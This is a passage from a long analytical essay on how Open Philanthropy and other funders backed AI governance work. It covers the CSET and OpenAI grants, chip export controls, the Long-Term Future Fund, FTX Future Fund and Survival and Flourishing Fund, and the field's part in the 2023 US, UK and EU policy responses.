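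Political support may not last either. The Trump administration decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip. A speaker at a briefing by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, said the H200 was nine times above the export control limit and six times better than the best chip then available to China. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, blames the policy change on China's threat to withhold rare earth materials, and thinks Washington is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

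None of this settles whether the controls make a catastrophe less likely. They ease Muehlhauser's worry about handing the lead to less careful countries, because a country with a secure lead can move slowly and test its systems properly, but it has to choose to do so. In September 2022 Sullivan had said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, a phrase CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats as the starting point of the policy. This sounds much like the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned against when it launched CSET. China might respond by taking more risks to catch up, or by refusing to negotiate limits on dangerous systems. If it learns to make the chips itself, the United States will have used up its best source of leverage before the most dangerous systems arrive.

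Open Philanthropy eventually backed the export controls. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* records a $240,597 grant in March 2025 to develop, and build support for, proposals to enforce them better. The grant shows how Open Philanthropy's opinion had moved, but it is not evidence that the controls are safe. The case that they denied China computing power is fairly good, but whether they reduced the risk of catastrophe depends on what American companies and officials do with the lead, which remains unsettled.

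### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain access to the laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Its staff thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

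They wanted to be closely involved with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. In their view only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, clearly qualified. They expected such organisations to affect how much safety research got done, how seriously other researchers took the risks, and how policy developed once transformative AI seemed close. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) and close study of future policy problems.

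The staff expected the amount to surprise readers. They thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within twenty years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. They also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, and preferred to be in a position to respond to whatever happened.

Open Philanthropy published no list of risks for the OpenAI grant like the one for CSET, though it did disclose a disagreement. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might increase them if it became important to keep some breakthroughs secure. This was sign uncertainty about the laboratory's founding strategy. OpenAI's later statements had reassured Open Philanthropy's staff, though they would not have been surprised by new disagreements.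 They did not discuss whether the grant might bring dangerous AI sooner.

They also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories mattered most. The grant therefore received less independent scrutiny than its size warranted.

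### Whether the grant sped up a race

Criticism came within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, pointed out that the grant was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must be getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a serious safety venture. People deciding later where to give or work would, he thought, take that endorsement as the settled opinion of those who cared about AI risk. A reader answered that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, so the $30 million grant might be a large share of OpenAI's cash in hand. Hoffman replied that in that case Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation whose work increased the danger.

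The reader was probably right about the cash. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending at roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the money. Defenders of the grant think OpenAI's original donors would have given more, or that it would have turned to investors sooner than 2019, when it set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In the latter case, the grant may have slightly delayed the commercial race. Sceptics reply that frontier research depends on luck as well as money, and that a poorer laboratory would have run fewer expensive experiments and might not have had results good enough to attract Microsoft.

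The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Many people who worried about AI risk went to work at OpenAI, and some of them helped make its models more capable. One supporter of the grant guessed that these people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The same person thought most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that the grant's benefits outweighed the harm. These are guesses, and small changes to them would change the overall verdict.

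Karnofsky defended the decision in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the reason for the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. A transcription of his overall judgement is garbled, but he seems to have ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

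The benefits are hard to check. Supporters say Karnofsky brought safety and governance into the board's discussions, and there are second-hand accounts of improvements that staff cannot describe for legal reasons. In 2018 OpenAI listed him on a small board alongside two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, so he was in a position to influence the laboratory. He left in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Toner joined the board that year.

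In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within a week, and she lost her seat. *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview with an expert on nonprofit law, offers an explanation. OpenAI had moved its employees into the for-profit company, which gave them a stake in its success, and the nonprofit had few defenders outside the board. Open Philanthropy had bought influence in a nonprofit laboratory, and that influence weakened as the for-profit company grew.

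If Altman's dismissal had lasted, many critics would probably think better of the grant. So far the harms are easier to trace than the benefits, partly because the people who know most about the benefits have said little. It is still unclear whether the grant did good overall, and a single outside estimate of how much it sped up progress would not settle the question.

### How a funder could doubt the goals and back the institutions

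Open Philanthropy had three main reasons for the CSET grant, and none required it to choose a policy. Good analysis is useful for many goals, including stopping a bad law. Matheny's record gave staff reason to expect that he would make sound choices on questions they could not foresee. Demand for the analysis already existed, since Congress had created a commission on AI and security in 2018 and few organisations could give policymakers technical advice.

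The case for funding OpenAI was similar but relied more on access. A director could push for safety in many possible futures, and very few laboratories were worth joining. But OpenAI was also advancing the technology that worried its funder, so the money could do harm even if every policy Karnofsky advocated was right. CSET, by contrast, could do harm mainly by giving bad advice.

In both cases Open Philanthropy avoided choosing a goal by letting someone else choose. Its own research on goals had produced few answers when CSET's staff began recommending chip controls. If a campaign group had asked Muehlhauser in 2020 for money to lobby for the same controls, it would have had to persuade him that the controls would do good. CSET did not have to, because Open Philanthropy had already decided to trust its judgement. The caution therefore held back small groups with an explicit policy much more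 than it restrained a large institution that adopted one later.

Delegation can still be the better choice. CSET's researchers knew more about chip supply chains than any grantmaker, and they could change their advice as circumstances changed. A funder's doubt about a policy counts for less once someone better informed has examined it. But specialists may still judge a policy by their own field's concerns. Khan and Flynn wrote mainly about weapons, surveillance and the security of democracies, and a policy could help with those without making a race to transformative AI safer.

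### What the early bets could buy

Early funders got a lot for their money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gained a board seat at OpenAI for $30 million, and two years later Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. CSET's founder, Matheny, was in the White House about two years after CSET launched, and the chip rule came within four years of the launch. That was fast for a new think tank, and it was possible because Matheny had hired people who already had careers in intelligence, defence and law. An institution that trained students would have taken longer.

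CSET's influence also lasted longer than Toner's seat on OpenAI's board, which she lost after a few days of conflict. That influence was spread over many people in different agencies, and it continued after individuals moved on. Matheny went on to run the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

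Open Philanthropy also failed to foresee the main problems with these bets. It worried that CSET might cause premature regulation or fail without Matheny, but the serious objection turned out to be about rivalry with China. At OpenAI, it worried about how widely the laboratory would share its work, but the larger problem was the pull of commercial investment. Waiting a year or two for more research on goals would probably not have revealed either problem. This weakens the case for delay, but it also shows that a careful list of risks offers little reassurance.

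Two grants are too few to tell whether betting early was a good policy in general. People remember CSET and OpenAI because both became important, while any early grants that achieved nothing get far less attention. A fair test would follow every early grant above some size and compare them with similar opportunities that the funder passed up. The results would still be hard to score, since experts disagree about whether even these two grants did good. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review of the OpenAI partnership at the end of its three years, and a published version would be a good place to start.

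## Other funders and the rules they used

Applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down could still approach a handful of other funders who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its caution about policy work would have mattered less if these funders did not share it. Some were readier to support policy work, but most had far less money to give, and the one that gave fastest collapsed within nine months.

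### Musk's gift and the Future of Life Institute

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was for research, some of it on policy. Open Philanthropy's early survey lists the questions FLI put to applicants, such as who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm and whether governments should ban some autonomous weapons. FLI also invited proposals for centres that would work out which AI policies deserved study, from binding global rules to guidelines inside one organisation. Muehlhauser was still asking much the same question six years later. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million, including a contribution from Open Philanthropy. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre that academics at Oxford and Cambridge planned to run together.

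FLI took positions without waiting for the answers. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers agreed on principles for developing AI safely. By 2021 it was lobbying the European Union to make the draft AI Act cover general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, as well as products built for one risky use. Muehlhauser's doubt about tighter regulation had little bearing on whether the Act should cover those systems, because the EU was going to pass a law anyway.

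FLI could do this without Open Philanthropy's approval. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million at the time, several times what Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI governance since 2015.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from people who want to improve the far future, and a few managers choose the grants. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it gave away about $1.35 million a year across all its causes in 2019 and 2020, roughly an eighth of what CSET's first grant provided annually. By one estimate, about half of its money has come from Open Philanthropy.

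In August 2022, weeatquince complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund invited policy applications but hardly ever funded them. weeatquince, who had worked on policy in Britain, could find only one grant for influencing policy in the fund's public reports, and had received it. Fund staff mentioned at least one more that they had not written up. The fund had also rejected five applicants known to weeatquince: someone at an established think tank, three groups hoping to found think tanks, and a group planning a mass campaign. Some applicants were told that their projects carried serious risks, which the managers could not specify, or that an anonymous adviser had objected. Others were told that a successful organisation might be hard to shut down if the managers changed their minds.

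Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, accepted much of this description in the comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including at GovAI, but she set a much higher bar for work that involved contact with policymakers. She could think of three grants for such work in the previous year, two of them to new projects. Organisations also faced a higher bar than other projects, because they tend to continue after a funder loses confidence in them.

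Bergal worried that a grantee might push a harmful policy, turn AI into a partisan issue, or leave officials thinking that people who care about the far future are incompetent or unpleasant to work with. A grantee might also establish itself first, so that better advocates who came later felt obliged to work through it. Kokotajlo and Oprea had described a similar danger in 2020.

Another commenter thought grantmakers overrated these dangers. Companies, officials, journalists and rival think tanks all try to influence a law, so a bad proposal has to get past many people who want something else. On partisanship, the commenter pointed to Flynn, whose 2017 post had warned against proposing concrete policies too early. Flynn ran for Congress as a Democrat in 2022, backed by two of the party's largest donors, and lost the primary. His campaign did not make concern for the far future a partisan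 issue, but this is weak evidence because he never faced a Republican. Bergal agreed that most grants were unlikely to produce bad laws or partisan fights, but she thought that anyone who meets with an official leaves an impression, whether or not the policy passes.

She also saw little to gain from most of the rejected projects. Many were about AI, and she did not think the field had good concrete requests to make of policymakers. She linked to Muehlhauser's essay *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in support, and Muehlhauser added a comment broadly agreeing with her. An applicant who went from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF for a second opinion was therefore likely to hear the same argument from people who relied partly on the same funding.

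The complainant, weeatquince, replied that low-risk requests were easy to find, and mentioned a database of more than 250 policy proposals for reducing existential risks. For example, governments could be cautious about military uses of AI and give departments reasons to hire people who understand risk. But weeatquince also expected AI policy in Britain to do very little about the largest risks, and none of the five rejected applications had been about AI. The complaint is therefore better evidence of a general reluctance to fund contact with officials than of anything specific to AI.

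Oliver Habryka, the manager most sceptical of policy work, had further objections. Many people had told him that they found it hard to think clearly inside government, and he thought it somewhat uncooperative for a movement to place its own people in official posts. He had discussed policy work with others for hundreds of hours, and most of them were pessimistic about most kinds of it, though often optimistic about one particular kind. Open Philanthropy, which funded policy fellowships, was less strict.

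This pattern of opinion makes it risky to rely on outside advice. The fund normally made a grant if one manager was excited about it, and its managers rarely vetoed each other's choices. But for policy grants they usually asked one or two outside experts, and they probably declined if an expert disliked the idea. The complaint had warned that such a system can set a higher bar than any single expert would. Suppose each expert would reject half of all proposals, for unrelated reasons. If every expert consulted must approve, one expert lets through half the proposals, two let through a quarter and three an eighth. In practice the experts' objections probably overlap, which would make the effect smaller.

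Public records also understate what these funders did. One of the fund's managers said nearly all policy applicants asked it not to publish their grants, so it often referred promising applicants to private donors. The manager knew of at least $20 million in policy grants besides CSET's, though that figure was not limited to AI.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

In the original complaint, critics of the LTFF advised applicants to try FLI or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which they considered more interested in policy. Much of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI. Several recommenders separately estimate how much good it would do to give each applicant another dollar, and software combines their estimates into grants. A project that one recommender strongly favours can win money even if the others doubt it.

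SFF had too little money for this rule to change much in AI governance. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts SFF's spending on all AI safety work at about $7 million in 2022, a tenth of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI that year. About half went to two technical groups, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records that the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb funded a $17,000 grant to GovAI in SFF's first round of 2021. SFF gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023 alone, including a grant to GovAI.

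The funders have since moved closer together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants from both Tallinn and Moskovitz for its 2026 round, including two to Epoch.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed a fund that tried to give money away quickly instead of waiting. Fortune (2022) reported that at its launch in February 2022 the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy.

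By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, mainly by letting other people find projects. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community of people working on these risks, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund also took open applications for three weeks, received more than 1,700 and accepted 69. Its staff chose 25 more projects themselves.

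| How the fund found projects | Grants and investments | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open applications | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Its own staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

The rows do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures. AI received about 15% of the money. At that pace the fund would have given about $60 million to AI in a full year, somewhat less than Open Philanthropy awarded for AI in 2022. Under the opposite approach, grantmaking was very fast overall but no faster than Open Philanthropy's on AI.

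The fund did not report how much it gave to AI policy. The only grant it described as supporting AI policy was $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to employ two people for three years, who would also work on skilled immigration. That is less than 1% of the $132 million. The true share was probably higher, because the fund described only some of its grants, and FTX later funded one of the applicants the LTFF had rejected. Still, Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in Anthropic, far more than his fund gave to AI governance.

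Money and quick decisions therefore did not produce a wave of AI policy projects in those four months. The fund had hoped that founders from outside its circle would start new organisations, but most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked on these subjects or belonged to the effective altruism movement. One reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time to plan an organisation, especially for someone with a full-time job. Even so, the result suggests that experienced people really were scarce, because the fund had money and was willing to spend it.

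Speed helped more with grants to individuals. A regrantor noticed a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he chose it over a job at a law firm, which he would probably have taken if the fund had been slower.

| Funder | Who had to be persuaded | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Its own staff, after an investigation | About $27 million for AI governance in 2022 |
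| Long-Term Future Fund | One manager and, for policy contact, usually an outside expert | About $1.35 million a year for all causes, 2019 and 2020 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A panel, on which one strong supporter could be enough | About $7 million for all AI safety work in 2022 |
| FTX Future Fund | Often one regrantor, followed by a quick check for harm | About $20 million for all AI work in its first four months |

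Even the FTX Future Fund looked for possible harm, and it admitted it may have rejected some good projects because it was unsure about their risks. Caution about policy was common among these funders, though they differed in how much doubt would stop a grant. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same essays, consulted the same small group of experts and sometimes hired one another's staff.

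### The collapse and Open Philanthropy's response

FTX failed in November 2022 amid fraud that prosecutors later proved. The Future Fund had by then awarded at least $160 million but had not paid out all of its multi-year grants. Berger wrote that some grantees had made plans around promised money that never arrived or that they had to give back. Fortune reported that the news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from another foundation linked to Bankman-Fried, learned that its 2023 and 2024 payments were on hold.

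Some organisations faced a difficult choice about money they had already received, because it might belong to FTX's customers. Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's former grantees, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for creditors. It also gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move on to other work. Failing to pay a promised grant can do more harm than refusing it, because people leave jobs and hire staff expecting the money.

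The collapse also disrupted the plans of Open Philanthropy, which had expected tens of billions to come from the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen by about half during 2022. In November, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, the areas it later renamed its GCR portfolio. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants, mostly small.

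Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, about a month after it had stopped applying. Staff had used the pause to decide on a new bar. They ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funds, by asking which of any two they would choose if they could make only one. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last between 20 and 50 years. At a real return of 5%, they could spend about 8% of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. They set the bar at the point in the ranking where they could sustain the level of spending and still increase it.

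About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had awarded in those 18 months went to grants that would have met the new standard outright. Another 30% went to grants that would have qualified under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%. He still expected total spending to hold steady or rise, because FTX's collapse had left so many good projects without a funder.

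The new bar had no numerical threshold. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to calculate the value of such grants per dollar, but he trusted none of the results more than informal judgement. Grantmakers learned the standard by comparing proposals with particular past grants, which applicants could not do. In a comment on the announcement, weeatquince wrote that this made it harder to start organisations that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams than ones that would depend on GiveWell, which explains its standards publicly. weeatquince also reported that the complaint about the LTFF had led some other funders to look into policy work.

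### Funders concerned with present harms

Philanthropists outside this circle had funded AI policy work for years without settling whether regulation would make transformative AI safer. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started in January 2017 with $27 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy gave to AI governance in all of 2022. Its backers included the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Hewlett Foundation, which later supported CSET as well. Most of its early money went to the MIT Media Lab and to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Researchers there examined self-driving cars, how algorithms affect news, and the software courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The fund also supported civil society groups in several countries.

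The court software shows why doubt about harm troubled these funders less. In 2016, journalists examined the scores that one such program had given to defendants in Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, it had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. A researcher can propose a change to such a program without forecasting how China will respond or when transformative AI will arrive. A court can try the change, and anyone with the records can see within a few years whether there are fewer errors. If the change makes things worse, the court can drop it.

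Some doubt remained even here, because when a court stops using a flawed score, the decision returns to judges, who have biases of their own. Mathematicians also showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Reformers therefore have to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, but they are choosing between known effects, which Muehlhauser could not do.

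Open Philanthropy could not share these funders' confidence, since better court software probably does little to prevent a catastrophe. But it could have used their method more often on narrow measures such as accident reporting, where officials could check the costs and results within a few years.

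## How ready the field was when attention surged in 2023

When ChatGPT came out, the AI governance field was small, based mainly in Britain and the United States, and much better at research than at politics. Over the following year its members had to deal with the US Senate, the White House, the British government and the European Union. How they coped is the best evidence of what the early grants had achieved.

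### What existed at the end of 2022

Nobody counted the field carefully at the time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a 2022 estimate of about 100 people working full-time on the non-technical side of AI safety (policy, governance and advocacy) and about 300 in technical research. Clarke's guess in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* was about 60, partly because it covered only people who cared about AI's very long-term effects.

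| What existed | Count | Date | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in AI governance out of concern for the far future | About 60 | January 2022 | One researcher's guess |
| Full-time staff in non-technical AI safety work | About 100 | 2022 | One person's estimate |
| Researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar | 45 | 2022 | A direct count, but academics choose their own labels |
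| Non-technical organisations already founded | 25 of the 45 on a 2025 list | End of 2022 | Founding years are mostly right, but the list misses some groups |
| Advocacy groups already founded | 3 of the 9 on the same list | End of 2022 | As above |
| AI fellows whom Open Philanthropy had placed | 10 | Summer 2022 | Open Philanthropy named them all |

The compiler of the 2025 list found organisations using an AI research tool, then visited their websites. The compiler guessed how many staff at each one worked on AI safety, which probably explains why CSET appears with 20 people when it had reported more than 50 in 2021. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it dealt with transformative AI. Others pointed to groups the list had missed, and a researcher at a technical laboratory said it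 had nearly twice the staff shown. Because the list overcounts some groups and undercounts or omits others, the same person's 2022 estimate of 100 is only a rough guide to the field's size.

The founding years are more reliable. Most of the institutions on the list existed before the surge, including GovAI, CSET, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. But few of them were in Washington. When Clarke sorted the field by region in January 2022, the Washington entry included only the US government and CSET, while the British entry included GovAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, a research centre at Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Washington's share grew later that year, when Open Philanthropy made its larger grants to CNAS and others.

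Hardly anyone specialised in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The 2025 list has three organisations in that category, METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, and dates all three to 2023. METR began earlier as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, so a little of this work was already under way.

Outside semiconductors, the field also had few finished proposals. Clarke's examples of policy work included a recommendation to keep AI out of nuclear command, a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development, and comments on the EU's draft AI Act. A commenter on the overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation, though the American chip controls arguably did so nine months later.

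### The first fellows

Open Philanthropy's most direct attempt to put people into government was its Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 it awarded $2,869,940 for the first class of 15, or about $190,000 a fellow (Open Philanthropy, 2022). The money supported the fellows and some of their hosts, and covered the programme's running costs.

According to Open Philanthropy's published list, ten of the fifteen fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the AI fellows went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. Two went to Congress, and one went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American computer networks. Few of the ten had built their careers at organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. Max Katz, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, was an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker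 Nvidia. Others came from the American Psychological Association and a start-up accelerator.

At the end of 2022, the programme had three AI fellows inside the federal government. Several people from CSET, such as Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, held more senior posts. For comparison, TechCongress, a fellowship that has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2015, expected to place 24 during 2023, according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023).

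In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship became the main programme of a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon placed fellows in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks for one or two years, according to a Chronicle of Philanthropy profile written when the organisation was a year old. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that more than a dozen AI fellows were in place by October 2023.

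The timing was partly luck. Heinrich's office took its first fellow in the summer of 2022, and a year later Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Heinrich and two other senators to prepare AI legislation. Nobody could have predicted this when Open Philanthropy awarded the money. If a funder places people in many offices, a few of those offices will become important, which is a good argument for funding capacity early.

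### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit founded the year before, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022, so in this case the funder had supported both the idea and the people behind it before attention surged.

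The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about licences, export controls or the right speed of progress could all sign it. The field could hardly have agreed on anything more specific. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter with a specific demand, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

### The Senate

In September 2023 Schumer began holding closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and critics of the industry. The three senators helping him were Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's specialised in biosecurity and, his office told Politico, did little work on AI. Photographs show at least two fellows at the September forum, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. Horizon had also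 placed fellows with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a licensing plan, and with the House Science Committee.

Grants made in 2022 had paid for some of the staff close to the negotiations. Their influence is harder to judge. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee hired a fellow permanently, but that fellow had spent most of the fellowship on a law about semiconductors and scientific research.

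Proposals to license AI came from several places at once. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked with Jason Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the proposal was not yet final. Muehlhauser's list of ideas from the same month included licences. Paul Scharre at CNAS, whose AI work Open Philanthropy had supported since 2020, and Sam Altman at OpenAI also recommended licensing. By September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had put licensing into a legislative framework.

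Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in the same month as Alstott's email and $10 million for biosecurity research in May. The AI grant probably came too late to pay for the proposal, and RAND said funders had no influence over its recommendations. Alstott and Matheny had learned the subject in earlier jobs, Matheny partly at CSET. Early funding had helped support several of the people who proposed licensing, but the funders had not asked for it in any of the grants.

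Alstott and Dewey Murdick of CSET, witnesses from the same institutions, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alarmed senators still had no bill that enough of them would vote for, and the experts did not agree on one either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended an Insight Forum, expected licences to entrench the largest companies. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, concluded that the forums and Schumer's accompanying framework had led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024.

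### The executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It was the most detailed American policy of the year, and the field contributed much more to it than to anything Congress did. Shortly beforehand, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", the Washington Examiner reported. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises a Politico report that credited RAND with a critical role. RAND replied that its purpose was to research important subjects and share the results.

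Senator Ted Cruz went further in a 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He cited reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. He also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show improper influence, so his account deserves some skepticism. But a RAND spokesperson acknowledged that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and Matheny's remark broadly supports the rest.

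Earlier grants had contributed to this mainly through people. Open Philanthropy first funded RAND's AI work only six months before the order. But Matheny had worked in the White House after leaving CSET, and Buchanan was still there, so White House staff already knew whom to ask when they wanted draft text quickly.

The White House's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems, but such tests hardly existed that year, and the field could not supply them in time. Nor could it make the order permanent, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Biden's order lasted until January 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).

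### Britain and the European Union

Rishi Sunak's government acted fastest. In spring 2023 it set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. In November it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Berger said Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to the summit. Politico claimed that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British policy on advanced AI, but gave no names or numbers to support this.

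The claim is plausible about ideas, since Britain had the densest cluster of organisations in Clarke's survey and several of them had been advising officials for years. But the taskforce still had to hire most of its technical staff from companies and universities, because no British institution had a testing team it could take over. The government paid them itself. Its initial £100 million was several times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI governance in 2022, so philanthropy contributed in Britain by helping to persuade a government that had the money to act.

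ChatGPT had little effect on the European Union's timetable, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. That draft barely covered general-purpose models. Negotiators added rules for them over the next two years and reached agreement in December 2023. All developers of such models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. A month before the agreement, France, Germany and Italy were still pressing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

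The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for such rules since 2021, and Clarke noted that several effective altruist organisations had commented on the draft. Open Philanthropy's grants had gone mostly to American and British institutions. Berger's list of the year's policy events to which grantees had contributed did not include the AI Act, though he did not claim the list was complete. The law also needed officials who understood the models, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, did not open until 2024.

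### "Well-prepared", and short of staff

In his review of 2023, Berger wrote that many grantees had worked on AI for years and "were well-prepared to play important roles in the policy debate". That seems hard to reconcile with his admission a few pages later that, after years of slow hiring, "we weren't staffed to take advantage of all of the opportunities" that came with the new interest in AI.

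Organisations that already had money could respond to the surge without waiting for a grantmaker. CSET could send its director to testify in September 2023 whether or not anyone at Open Philanthropy had time to read a new proposal. People who approached Open Philanthropy for the first time that year needed a grantmaker to investigate them, so a shortage of grantmakers hurt new and small groups most. RAND received $15.5 million in two months, partly because Open Philanthropy already knew and trusted Matheny, who could spend the money at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's governance team did not issue its first open request for proposals until 2024, the second year of the surge.

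Both claims can therefore be true, but Berger's standard for "well-prepared" was fairly low. He was reviewing his own organisation's work while the press was accusing it of having too much influence, and he counted playing an important role in a debate as enough. By that standard the evidence supports him. Grantees wrote the extinction statement, helped with the British summit and advised on the American order. They also took part in the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which brought together Chinese and American scientists.

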